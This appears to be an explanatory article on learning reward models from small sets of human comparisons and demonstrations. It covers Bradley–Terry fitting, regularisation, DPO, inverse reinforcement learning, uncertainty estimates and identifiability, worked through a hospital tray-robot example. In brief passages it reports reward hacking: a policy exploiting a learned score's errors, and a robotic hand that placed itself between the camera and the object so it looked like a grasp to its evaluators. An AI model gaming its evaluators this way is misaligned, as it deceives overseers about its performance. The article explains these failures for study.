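# Learning reward models from small sets of human behaviour data

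## What is a reward model, and why learn one from behaviour?

A reward model is a learned function that scores what an agent does. Engineers fit it to a record of human behaviour, usually choices between two options or examples of a task done well, and then train the agent to earn high scores from it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Engineers learn the reward from behaviour because for many tasks nobody can write a formula for it, though people can often recognise a good result.

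### The basic terms

Our example is a hospital robot that carries meal trays from the kitchen to the wards. The agent is the robot's control system. At each moment it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as speeding up, turning or waiting. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. The recorded sequence of states and actions from one trip is a trajectory, and a part of it, such as ten seconds outside the lift, is a segment. To keep the arithmetic easy, we describe each recorded trip with two numbers: the minutes it saved compared with the usual delivery time, and its near-collisions with people or trolleys.

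The true reward is the score that would express what the hospital staff want. Suppose it has the form *a* × (minutes saved) − *b* × (near-collisions), with *a* and *b* positive and unknown. A reward model is an estimate of that score, and learning it here only requires estimating how many saved minutes would offset one near-collision.

Two kinds of human data could help. A demonstration is a trip that a porter drives by remote control. A comparison is a label from a nurse who watches recordings of two trips and marks the better one. Suppose the nurse prefers a trip that saved four minutes with no near-collision to one that saved six minutes with one. If her choices follow the formula, then 4*a* > 6*a* − *b*, so the penalty for a near-collision outweighs two saved minutes. She then prefers a trip that saved nine minutes with one near-collision to the four-minute trip, so 9*a* − *b* > 4*a*.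 The penalty is therefore equivalent to between two and five saved minutes. Real people are less consistent, so practical methods model the probability of choosing a trip as rising with its reward advantage over the other.

An offline dataset is a fixed record, such as last winter's trips with the nurses' labels. The learner cannot add to it by sending the robot down a corridor it hasn't tried.

### Two stages

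The first stage fits the reward model to the human data. The second trains a policy to maximise the reward model's score, with the robot practising in a simulator or in the corridors. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) counts three steps, because it treats collecting feedback as a separate step.

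Splitting the work this way saves human labour. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is more than a nurse would supervise, but the reward model can score the practice trips instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. If the robot behaves badly, the split also lets engineers check separately whether the reward model is wrong or the policy has failed to maximise it. However, learning the reward adds a new way to fail, since a policy optimised hard enough against a learned score will end up exploiting the score's errors.

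### Why not write the reward by hand?

A reward model is unnecessary when performance on a task can be scored directly. A game comes with a score, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large language model from NVIDIA, describes software-engineering training in which the reward comes from running hidden tests on the model's code.

Problems arise when no such check exists. *Learning from humans*, an explainer in The Gradient, uses the example of driving, where a hand-written reward would need an exhaustive list of relevant behaviours and a weight for each, including how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. The hospital robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the reward counts only minutes saved, the best policy barges through the corridors. If it also includes a penalty for near-collisions, someone has to choose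 the size of that penalty, and the reward must still account for wet floors and soup. Christiano and colleagues point to a further difficulty in tasks like scrambling an egg, where the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors and it is unclear how to construct one. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not anyone's preferences.

### Why not copy people?

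Imitation is a serious alternative to learning a reward model. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning on expert demonstrations to train a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends it as simple, effective and broadly applicable. According to *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), it has become a dominant way to train robots that handle objects, partly because it needs no reward engineering. A cloned policy also has no learned score to exploit, and it is trained to copy what people actually did, which matters a lot around patients. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that reward-based training can damage what a robot already does well.

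A theoretical argument also casts doubt on the need for a separate reward model. Engineers can use comparisons to train a policy directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this for language models by adjusting the model's own probabilities to favour the preferred response. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe that learning a reward model first can only lose information from the data, and that training the policy against that reward model adds none. They prove that both methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions, including perfect optimisation and equally expressive reward models and policies.

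One reason to learn a reward model is that small errors compound when a robot copies demonstrations. A cloned robot drifts slightly from the porter's path, reaches a position that no demonstration contains, makes a larger error there, and drifts further. This is called covariate shift. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues note that people cannot easily demonstrate movement for a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's, but they can watch it and say which attempt looked better. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) adds that imitation puts more of a burden on the human and cannot significantly exceed human performance.

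Another reason is that a reward function can carry over to new settings. In a passage that The Gradient quotes, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the hospital opens a new wing, the porters' old routes won't help much there, but the penalty for a near-collision probably still applies.

Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which the two-stage procedure beat training a policy directly on the same kind of data, and they ran controlled experiments on text summarisation to find out why. The explanation they favour is that a rule for judging behaviour can be much simpler than a rule for producing good behaviour. In the hospital example, the judging rule is a single number, while the policy has to cover steering through every corridor at every hour. Limited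 data may be enough to learn the simpler rule, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is about as strong a claim as their evidence supports.

Much therefore depends on whether judging behaviour is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues state this as an assumption and concede that it can fail, for example on yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as giving it. If the hospital only wants trays delivered the way its porters already deliver them, in the same corridors, cloning is the sensible first attempt. A learned reward is worth the added complexity when the task is hard to demonstrate, when conditions will change, or when the aim is to do better than the people who supplied the data. Engineers can also combine the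 two methods. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* starts the agent from imitation and then improves it with a reward model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same order for language models, where developers fine-tune on instructions, then fit a reward model to human comparisons, then apply reinforcement learning.

### A short history

The oldest of these lines of work starts from demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They found that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy is optimal for it.

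Seventeen years later, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled up learning from comparisons. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 answers per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, using 900 answers and less than an hour of human time.

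One of their side experiments is especially relevant to offline datasets, because they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. Performance was poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had not covered the behaviour that the agent later produced. They concluded that human feedback should be collected throughout training rather than in one static batch.

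In 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed a research programme based on the method for alignment, the problem of making agents act as their users intend. They said success was not guaranteed, and they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. Around the same time, researchers began applying the technique to language. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) identifies work on summarising text as the turning point, because it set the pattern of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it. In 2023 Casper and colleagues called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

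Learned rewards are still widely used. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes one used to train the model's chat behaviour, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to improve image generators. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a general-purpose reward model for robots, built from over a million trajectories across 21 types of robot.

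### Why the data are scarce, and what "small" means

Human preference data is expensive to collect. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a smaller commercial contract costs about $500,000, and says that buyers must book annotators in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. The labels also become less useful over time, because comparisons of one model's responses help less in training a different model. Many teams give up on collecting their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, describes a language model trained using another group's published reward model, with no new human labels.

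In other settings money would not help much, because only one person can answer. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, fitted a separate reward for each wearer of a motorised walking aid. For each comparison, the wearer walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, took a short break, and walked for 20 seconds with another. The researchers chose to stop at 12 comparisons per person to avoid fatigue and to keep people from forgetting the first option.

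The remaining obstacle is danger. A reward model for the tray robot would benefit from labelled examples of bad trips, but no hospital will let a robot bump into patients to produce them. Liang and colleagues report that, more generally, human preference labels for robot trajectories are limited and detailed labels for failed attempts are expensive, although a reward model often has to score failures once training begins.

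Dataset sizes vary widely between fields. *RRC* (2026) trained chat reward models on HelpSteer3, a public collection of 40,500 labelled preference examples, which is at the upper end of what counts as small.

| Setting | What people compare | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hip exoskeleton, one wearer (Ramella and colleagues) | Two patterns of assistance | 12 |
| Simulated robot, one task (Christiano and colleagues) | Two short clips | 700 |
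| Atari game, one game (Christiano and colleagues) | Two short clips | 5,500 |
| Chat responses (*RRC*) | Two responses to a prompt | 40,500 |
| Image generation (Ban and colleagues) | Two images | about 5 million |

Whether a dataset is small depends on how complex the reward is. Twelve comparisons can reveal a fair amount about a reward with six adjustable weights, like the exoskeleton's, but forty thousand cover only a small part of what people might ask a chatbot. Lambert similarly complains that preference data for language models in general are sparse relative to the complexity they have to represent.

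### Two different errors

A learned reward can be wrong because it was learned from too little data. After two answers, the tray robot's designers know only that a near-collision is as bad as a delay of somewhere between two and five minutes. If they guess three minutes and the correct figure is four and a half, the robot will take some risks that the nurse would have refused. More well-chosen comparisons reduce this error.

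A learned reward model can also be wrong because the data do not show what people want. If the nurses judge each trip from a camera over the ward door, they will see when the tray arrives but not what happens in the corridor. They will prefer the faster trip every time, and the fitted penalty for a near-collision will fall towards zero. A thousand more answers would make the designers more confident in the model without correcting this error. Casper and colleagues describe a real case in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from the viewer's angle this looked like a grasp.

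Casper and colleagues distinguish problems that better practice within RLHF could fix, such as a poor camera angle, from problems that would remain, such as the trade-off between the cost and quality of labels. This distinction is related to the one between these two errors, but does not match it. Testing the hospital's reward model on nurses' answers that it never saw in training can expose the first error. It will miss the second, because the nurses relied on the same camera for those answers.

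## How is a reward model fitted to choices and demonstrations?

Engineers fit a reward model by adjusting it until the recorded human choices become probable, using a formula that links rewards to choices. For choices between two options, this formula is usually the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo.

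### From a choice to a loss

Let R(A) and R(B) be the total rewards of two trips, each the sum of the rewards along the way. The Bradley–Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two trips with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward advantage of 1 raises the better trip's chance to 73%, an advantage of 2 to 88%, and an advantage of 5 to more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

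The loss measures how badly a candidate reward predicts the answers. For each comparison, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward gave to the person's actual answer:

loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)).

An answer adds 0.11 to the loss if its predicted probability under the reward was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. Minimising the total loss over all comparisons finds the reward under which the recorded answers were most likely, so statisticians call the result a maximum-likelihood estimate.

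### Fitting the tray robot's reward

The tray robot's reward has the form *a* × (minutes saved) − *b* × (near-collisions). A reward like this is linear, meaning that it multiplies each measured feature by a weight and adds up the results. The difference in reward between two trips then depends only on the differences in their features. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, this turns the problem into logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. The procedure is short:

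1. For each comparison, subtract the rejected trip's features from the preferred trip's.
2. Set the weights to zero and calculate the probability that they give to each recorded answer.
3. Change each weight in proportion to its feature difference times the shortfall, which is one minus that probability, added up over the comparisons.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new weights until they stop changing.

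Suppose a nurse compares two trips that each saved four minutes, and she prefers the one without a near-collision. The minutes cancel, so the reward difference is just *b*, the penalty for a near-collision. The loss is 0.69 when *b* is 0, 0.13 when *b* is 2 and 0.007 when *b* is 5. It keeps falling as *b* grows, so fitting to this single answer increases the penalty without limit.

The same thing happens in sports rankings, where Fang and colleagues note that a player who beats every opponent gets an infinite estimated strength. They cite a 1957 result that a finite estimate exists only if, for every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Small datasets often don't meet this kind of condition.

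The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a cost for large weights. Take a cost of 0.05 times the squared weight. The data now push *b* up with a force of one minus the predicted probability, while the penalty pulls it down with a force of 0.1*b*. If each update moves the weight by exactly the net force, *b* goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.83, then 1.05, and settles near 1.63. At that value the reward predicts the nurse's choice with a probability of about 84%. With three such comparisons, all answered the same way, the data push three times as hard against the same penalty. The weight settles near 2.43 and the prediction rises to about 92%. (This assumes that the loss is a sum. Some implementations average it over the comparisons, and then three identical answers give 1.63 again unless someone also weakens the penalty.)

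The weight on minutes saved stays at zero throughout because its feature difference is zero. This poorly reflects what the nurse wants. Under the fitted reward, a robot that never leaves the kitchen gets the top score, because it has no near-collisions and is not penalized for being late.

Comparisons in which the minutes differ would fix this. The nurse's two answers in the earlier example showed that a near-collision was as bad as a delay of between two and five minutes. Fitting to those two answers alone, with the same penalty on both weights, gives *a* ≈ 0.74 and *b* ≈ 2.04, so a near-collision is as bad as a delay of about 2.8 minutes. This figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends as much on the penalty as on the nurse's answers. For the same two answers, weakening the penalty towards zero raises the estimate to 3.5 minutes.

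### Offsets, scale and normalisation

Adding 100 to the reward of every trip changes no prediction, because the 100 cancels when one trip's reward is subtracted from another's. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level. Statisticians who want a unique answer impose a convention, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero. In a chatbot's reward model, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since people usually compare two responses to the same prompt.

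The offset can cause problems later. If people compare clips of equal length, their answers can't be used to detect a constant added to the reward at every second. But that constant matters once the robot can choose how long a trip takes, because a positive constant encourages longer trips and a negative one encourages shorter trips.

Another problem with the scale is that it depends on the amount of data. The nurse's penalty rose from 1.63 to 2.43 when she gave the same answer three times instead of once. The increase reflects more evidence, not a stronger dislike of near-collisions. A reinforcement-learning algorithm would still receive larger rewards, and its settings usually suit a particular range. Engineers therefore normalise the scores before training the policy. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled theirs to have zero mean and a constant standard deviation, and gave the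 undetermined offset as a reason. With only one active weight, as here, normalising makes the two fitted rewards identical.

### Neural networks

We chose the tray robot's two features ourselves. Where nobody can list the right features, a neural network can learn them. Christiano and colleagues used a network that takes an observation and an action and outputs one number. They added up those numbers over each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun describe the common method of taking a pretrained model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. The remaining layers supply the features, 4,096 of them in a mid-sized model such as LLaMA 7B.

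The loss is the same as before, but the engineers process the comparisons in small batches and adjust all the layers together, and the network may end up with different weights depending on its starting weights. For simulated robots, for example, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) used reward networks with three layers of 256 units, trained on 5,000 pairs of trajectory fragments in batches of 64 for 10,000 steps.

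Such a flexible network can memorise a few hundred answers, so regularisation matters even more. Christiano and colleagues held out part of the data and tuned the penalty to keep the loss on it between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would suggest memorising, and a lower one too strong a penalty.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also changes the formula to allow for slips. Under plain Bradley–Terry, the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but a tired annotator sometimes hits the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. The paper therefore assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. A single mistaken label can then add at most about 3 to the loss. Without this allowance, the loss from that label would keep growing with the reward gap, and one slip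 could distort the whole fit. The researchers split the label evenly when annotators called two clips equally good, and dropped the pair when annotators could not compare them.

### The same likelihood without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons directly, uses this same loss. It starts from the usual second stage for language models, in which the policy π maximises reward minus τ times its KL divergence from a reference policy π₀, normally the model before preference training. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Liu, Shi and Sun show that, for a prompt *x*, the best policy gives each response *y* a probability proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/τ). Solving for the reward gives *r*(*x*,*y*) = τ log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels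 when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the fixed reference model give to the two responses. Engineers can minimise it by ordinary supervised training. The reward is still implicit in how much more likely a response has become, but the method never fits it separately. The method also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Liu, Shi and Sun judge that a separate reward model can be the better choice when data are scarce or the assumed model of choice is doubtful.

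### Rankings

Annotators often rank several options at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best of the set, then the best of what is left, and so on. If a nurse ranks three trips A, B, C, the probability is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))) × exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))).

With two options, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Instead of using the full formula, many teams split each ranking into pairs, which turns a ranking of four responses into six comparisons that are not independent. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed both methods for linear rewards. Both converge as data accumulate, but the full formula has smaller variance in large samples, so it makes better use of the same labels.

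### A demonstration as a choice among everything possible

Demonstrations look like a different kind of evidence, because nobody hands the porter a list of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat them as choices anyway. When a porter steers the robot down the back corridor, he passes over every other trip that he could have driven. The formula keeps its shape and gains a longer denominator:

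P(demonstrated trip) = exp(βR(demonstrated trip)) / sum of exp(βR(trip)) over all possible trips.

This is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model of a demonstrator. β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero he chooses a trip at random, and when it is large he almost always takes the best one. A comparison is the case with two possible trips. Because β only appears multiplied by the reward, we cannot tell from the choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Many methods set β to 1.

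*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) starts with a distribution over all trajectories and derives the Bradley–Terry model by restricting the options to two. It then fits one reward to both demonstrations and pairwise choices by adding their log-likelihoods, with a weight on the demonstrations. The step from many options to two relies on Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. People's choices do not always satisfy this axiom, and are not always even noisily rational.

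The best-known method for demonstrations leads to the same formula from a different starting point. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) set out to address the degeneracy that Ng and Russell had found, where many rewards explain the same behaviour. They looked for a distribution over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrator's. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further preferences. This distribution is the formula above with β equal to 1. Fitting moves each weight by the gap between the demonstrated amount of its feature and the amount predicted under the current weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this rule.

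Suppose the porter has three possible trips. The first saves four minutes with no near-collisions, the second saves six minutes with one, and the third, a very cautious trip, saves no time and has none. He drives the first. With all weights at zero, the model gives the three trips equal probability, so it predicts averages of 3.3 minutes saved and 0.33 near-collisions. The porter saved more time and had fewer near-collisions than predicted, so the first update raises both the weight on minutes saved and the penalty for near-collisions.

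The nurse's comparison could not do that, because both of her trips saved four minutes. Jeon and colleagues draw the same contrast in a small grid world with a rug and a goal. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal gives no information about the goal, but a demonstration does, because some of the paths the person did not choose never reach it.

The extra information comes from an assumption about what the porter could have done. If we remove the cautious trip from the list, perhaps because the robot's controls have no slow setting, the predicted average becomes five minutes, and fitting to the same demonstration now lowers the weight on minutes. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the set of options behind a demonstration, and that a wrong guess about it can lead to a worse reward.

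A denominator with many terms also takes a lot of computation, and the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them all by working backwards from the end states and then forwards from the start, adding up probabilities as they went. They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type and turns. To save time, they counted only reasonably good routes as options. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, against 72% for a model that picks the fastest route. The closest rival method reached 78%, so most of the gain came from learning drivers' preferences, and only about one percentage point came from the maximum-entropy formula.

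With comparisons, a computer only has to add up the rewards of two recorded trips and doesn't need to work out what else the robot might have done.

### One reward or many?

The methods described so far produce a single best-fitting reward. For the nurse's one comparison, that reward has a penalty of 1.63 and a weight of zero on minutes. The zero gives no information about her, although it looks as reliable as the penalty.

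A Bayesian method keeps every reward that remains plausible. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the answers to get a posterior. Fang and colleagues observe that a penalised fit is the most probable point of a posterior, so the earlier penalty of 0.05 times the squared weight corresponds to a bell-shaped prior around zero with a standard deviation of about 3.2. After the nurse's single answer, the posterior still leaves a 16% chance that she likes near-collisions. After three answers, the chance is about 2.5%. For minutes saved, the posterior stays identical to the prior however many such answers she gives, so she remains as likely to want slow trips as fast ones.

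An ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation. Engineers train several reward models on the same data and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. If every member of a linear ensemble is trained with a penalty that pulls its weights towards zero, every member ends with a weight of exactly zero on minutes, the unvaried feature, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty about a weight that the data don't constrain. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) points out that regularising removes the diversity where there are no data, while not regularising risks overfitting. It proposes pulling each member's weights towards a separate random draw from the prior. Two members whose draws for minutes were −2 and 4 keep those weights, so they still disagree.

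| Method, after one comparison | Penalty for a near-collision | Weight on minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Single penalised fit | 1.63 | 0 |
| Bayesian posterior | average 2.2, standard deviation 2.3 | average 0, standard deviation 3.2 |
| Linear ensemble, all pulled towards zero | 1.63 in every member | 0 in every member |
| Linear ensemble, each pulled towards its own draw | between 0.5 and 3.5 in about two-thirds of members | as varied as the prior |

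Neural ensembles are less prone to false agreement, because networks with different random starts converge to different solutions. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that different starts alone gave a diverse enough set of rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models trained on the same 50,000 or so labelled pairs of chatbot responses still disagreed substantially, and by more than a constant offset. A member with large outputs would dominate the ensemble's average, so Christiano and colleagues normalised each member's outputs before averaging. They also trained each member on a different random resample of the comparisons.

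Computing an exact posterior for a large network is infeasible, so Bayesian methods usually cover only its last layer. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) first trained a network to produce features from Atari screens, then froze it and inferred only the weights of a linear reward on those features. Since the features of each recorded game never changed, they could compute them once and test new weights with little extra computation. They drew 100,000 plausible rewards in five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods for demonstrations had to solve a new planning problem for every reward tested.

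The Laplace approximation is quicker still. It finds the single best fit and puts a bell curve around it, with a width set by the curvature of the loss. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to the last layer of an already trained reward model, which has about 512 weights. In the nurse's example, the approximation gives the minutes the full spread of the prior, which is exactly right, but puts the chance that she likes near-collisions at 21% instead of 16%, because the true posterior is lopsided. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that, unlike with an ensemble, engineers can draw as many rewards as they like from the fitted curve. The weakness of any last-layer method is that it treats the features as fixed, so if the frozen layers never learned to detect wet floors,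 the spread in the final weights won't show that the reward ignores them.

Engineers use these spreads to choose which comparison to ask for next and to make a policy cautious where the reward is uncertain. The choice of method may matter less than the choice of underlying model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles and Bayesian methods for language models on the accuracy of their predictions and how well their confidence matched the results. It found that the underlying model's size and starting point made the most difference. Most earlier work had started from a general-purpose model, but one already tuned for scoring responses would probably have worked better.

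## What could unlimited behaviour data reveal about what a person wants?

Unlimited data would narrow the range of plausible rewards but would rarely leave only one. Some gaps come from the choice of questions. The nurse who only compared trips that saved four minutes would never reveal her weight on minutes, but her answers about other trips could. Other gaps would remain no matter how much data of the same kind anyone collected.

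A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far the common kinds of data fall short of identifying the reward. They group rewards that would produce the same data. Unlimited data lead the learner to the right group, but which reward it returns from that group depends on details of the algorithm, such as the regularisation, and not on the person. This is harmless if every reward in the group gives the same result in use. For example, to find the tray robot's best route, engineers only need a reward under which that route is best.

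### Potential shaping

The best-known way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It turns a reward R into a new reward R′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less. The potential Φ gives each state a number of our choosing, except that it must be zero where a trip ends. Φ is like height on a hill, and the new reward adds to the agent's total when it climbs and subtracts the same amount when it comes down. Over a complete trip these changes cancel, and only −Φ(start) remains.

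Suppose the tray robot can reach the ward by the lift or by a back corridor. Reward A for each leg is minus the number of minutes it takes. To make Reward B, we set γ to 1 and give the kitchen a potential of 4, the lift 10, and the back corridor and the ward 0.

| Leg | Reward A | Shaping term | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to lift | −1 | 10 − 4 | 5 |
| Lift to ward | −2 | 0 − 10 | −12 |
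| **Whole trip by lift** | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Kitchen to back corridor | −2 | 0 − 4 | −6 |
| Back corridor to ward | −3 | 0 − 0 | −3 |
| **Whole trip by back corridor** | −5 | −4 | −9 |

The lift's total is 2 higher under both rewards. An engineer who read Reward B literally would conclude that the staff love it when a tray reaches the lift and hate it when the tray leaves. But a robot trained on Reward B would behave just as well as one trained on Reward A.

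### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Demonstrations also hide a change to the reward that Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. When an action has an uncertain outcome, the demonstrator has to choose it for its average reward. We can therefore raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing his choices, as long as the average stays the same.

The table gives their main results for an environment with finitely many states. "Noisy" means the person follows the Boltzmann model from the previous section, with a known β.

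| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that would leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the person goes |
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping, redistribution, and any change to events that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting point, and any change to events that the agent can never reach |
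| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Changes to impossible events only |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | Multiplying by a positive number, changes to impossible events and, in some environments, much more |

Comparisons of segments reveal more than comparisons of whole trips because they give information about the steps within a trip. A nurse who compares the leg from the kitchen to the lift with the leg from the kitchen to the back corridor would prefer the first 73% of the time under Reward A, and almost always under Reward B. However, the proof of the result for segments relies on a comparison that no annotator is asked to make, between a single step and an empty segment in which nothing happens. Comparisons of clips of equal length still can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every second.

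In the Boltzmann model, a nurse who makes mistakes reveals more about what she wants than one who never does. She makes more mistakes when two trips are close in value, so her error rate shows how far apart they are. Perfect answers show only which trip is better. That is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because choosing between a safe route and a gamble depends on how much better the good outcome is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. If the nurse's mistakes come from boredom, her error rate doesn't show how close the trips are in value.

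Later work has extended these results, but the ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for demonstrations in continuous environments, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the failure is "not a quirk of any particular estimator".

### When the ward changes

In the environment where people recorded the data, most of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues find that every source in the table except error-free comparisons is enough to compute an optimal policy. They caution that if training stops short of the optimum, a nearly optimal policy under the learned reward may be a poor one under the true reward. Potential shaping avoids this problem because it preserves the ranking of all policies, but a change to the reward that only keeps the best actions best can reorder the other policies.

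The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. Suppose the ward has a side door. Half the time the passage behind it is clear, and half the time a linen trolley blocks it. The porter cannot see which until he has opened the door, and then he has to go on. He can instead take a longer route, which has a reward of −2. The learned reward below is a redistribution of the true one, so it fits unlimited demonstrations perfectly. The hospital then rearranges the ward and stores its trolleys behind the side door, so one blocks the passage nine times out of ten.

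| | Passage clear | Trolley in the way | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side door, true reward | 2 | −4 | −1 | −3.4 |
| Side door, learned reward | −6 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Way round, both rewards | | | −2 | −2 |

Before the change, the side door is the better route under both rewards. Afterwards the staff want the robot to go round, but a robot following the learned reward goes through the door to look for trolleys. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's outcome probabilities have changed, for any number, some reward that fits the old demonstrations gives the action that average value.

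This result requires the reward to depend on the outcome of an action. Engineers can rule out redistribution by making the reward depend only on the state and the action, but then potential shaping becomes a problem. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the shaping term for such rewards contains the average potential of the next state under the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the shaping terms no longer cancel.

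A better remedy is to collect data that fill the gap. A nurse who watches one recording with a clear passage and one with a trolley can say which is better, and that comparison rules out the learned reward in the table. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Another option is to record porters in several wards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments guarantee transfer, even if they do not fully identify the reward. "Sufficiently different" here means that the matrices of outcome probabilities are linearly independent. Neither remedy helps with places that the robot has never been able to enter. If the new layout opens a corridor that was always locked, the algorithm will have assigned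 it an arbitrary reward.

### Separating goals from errors

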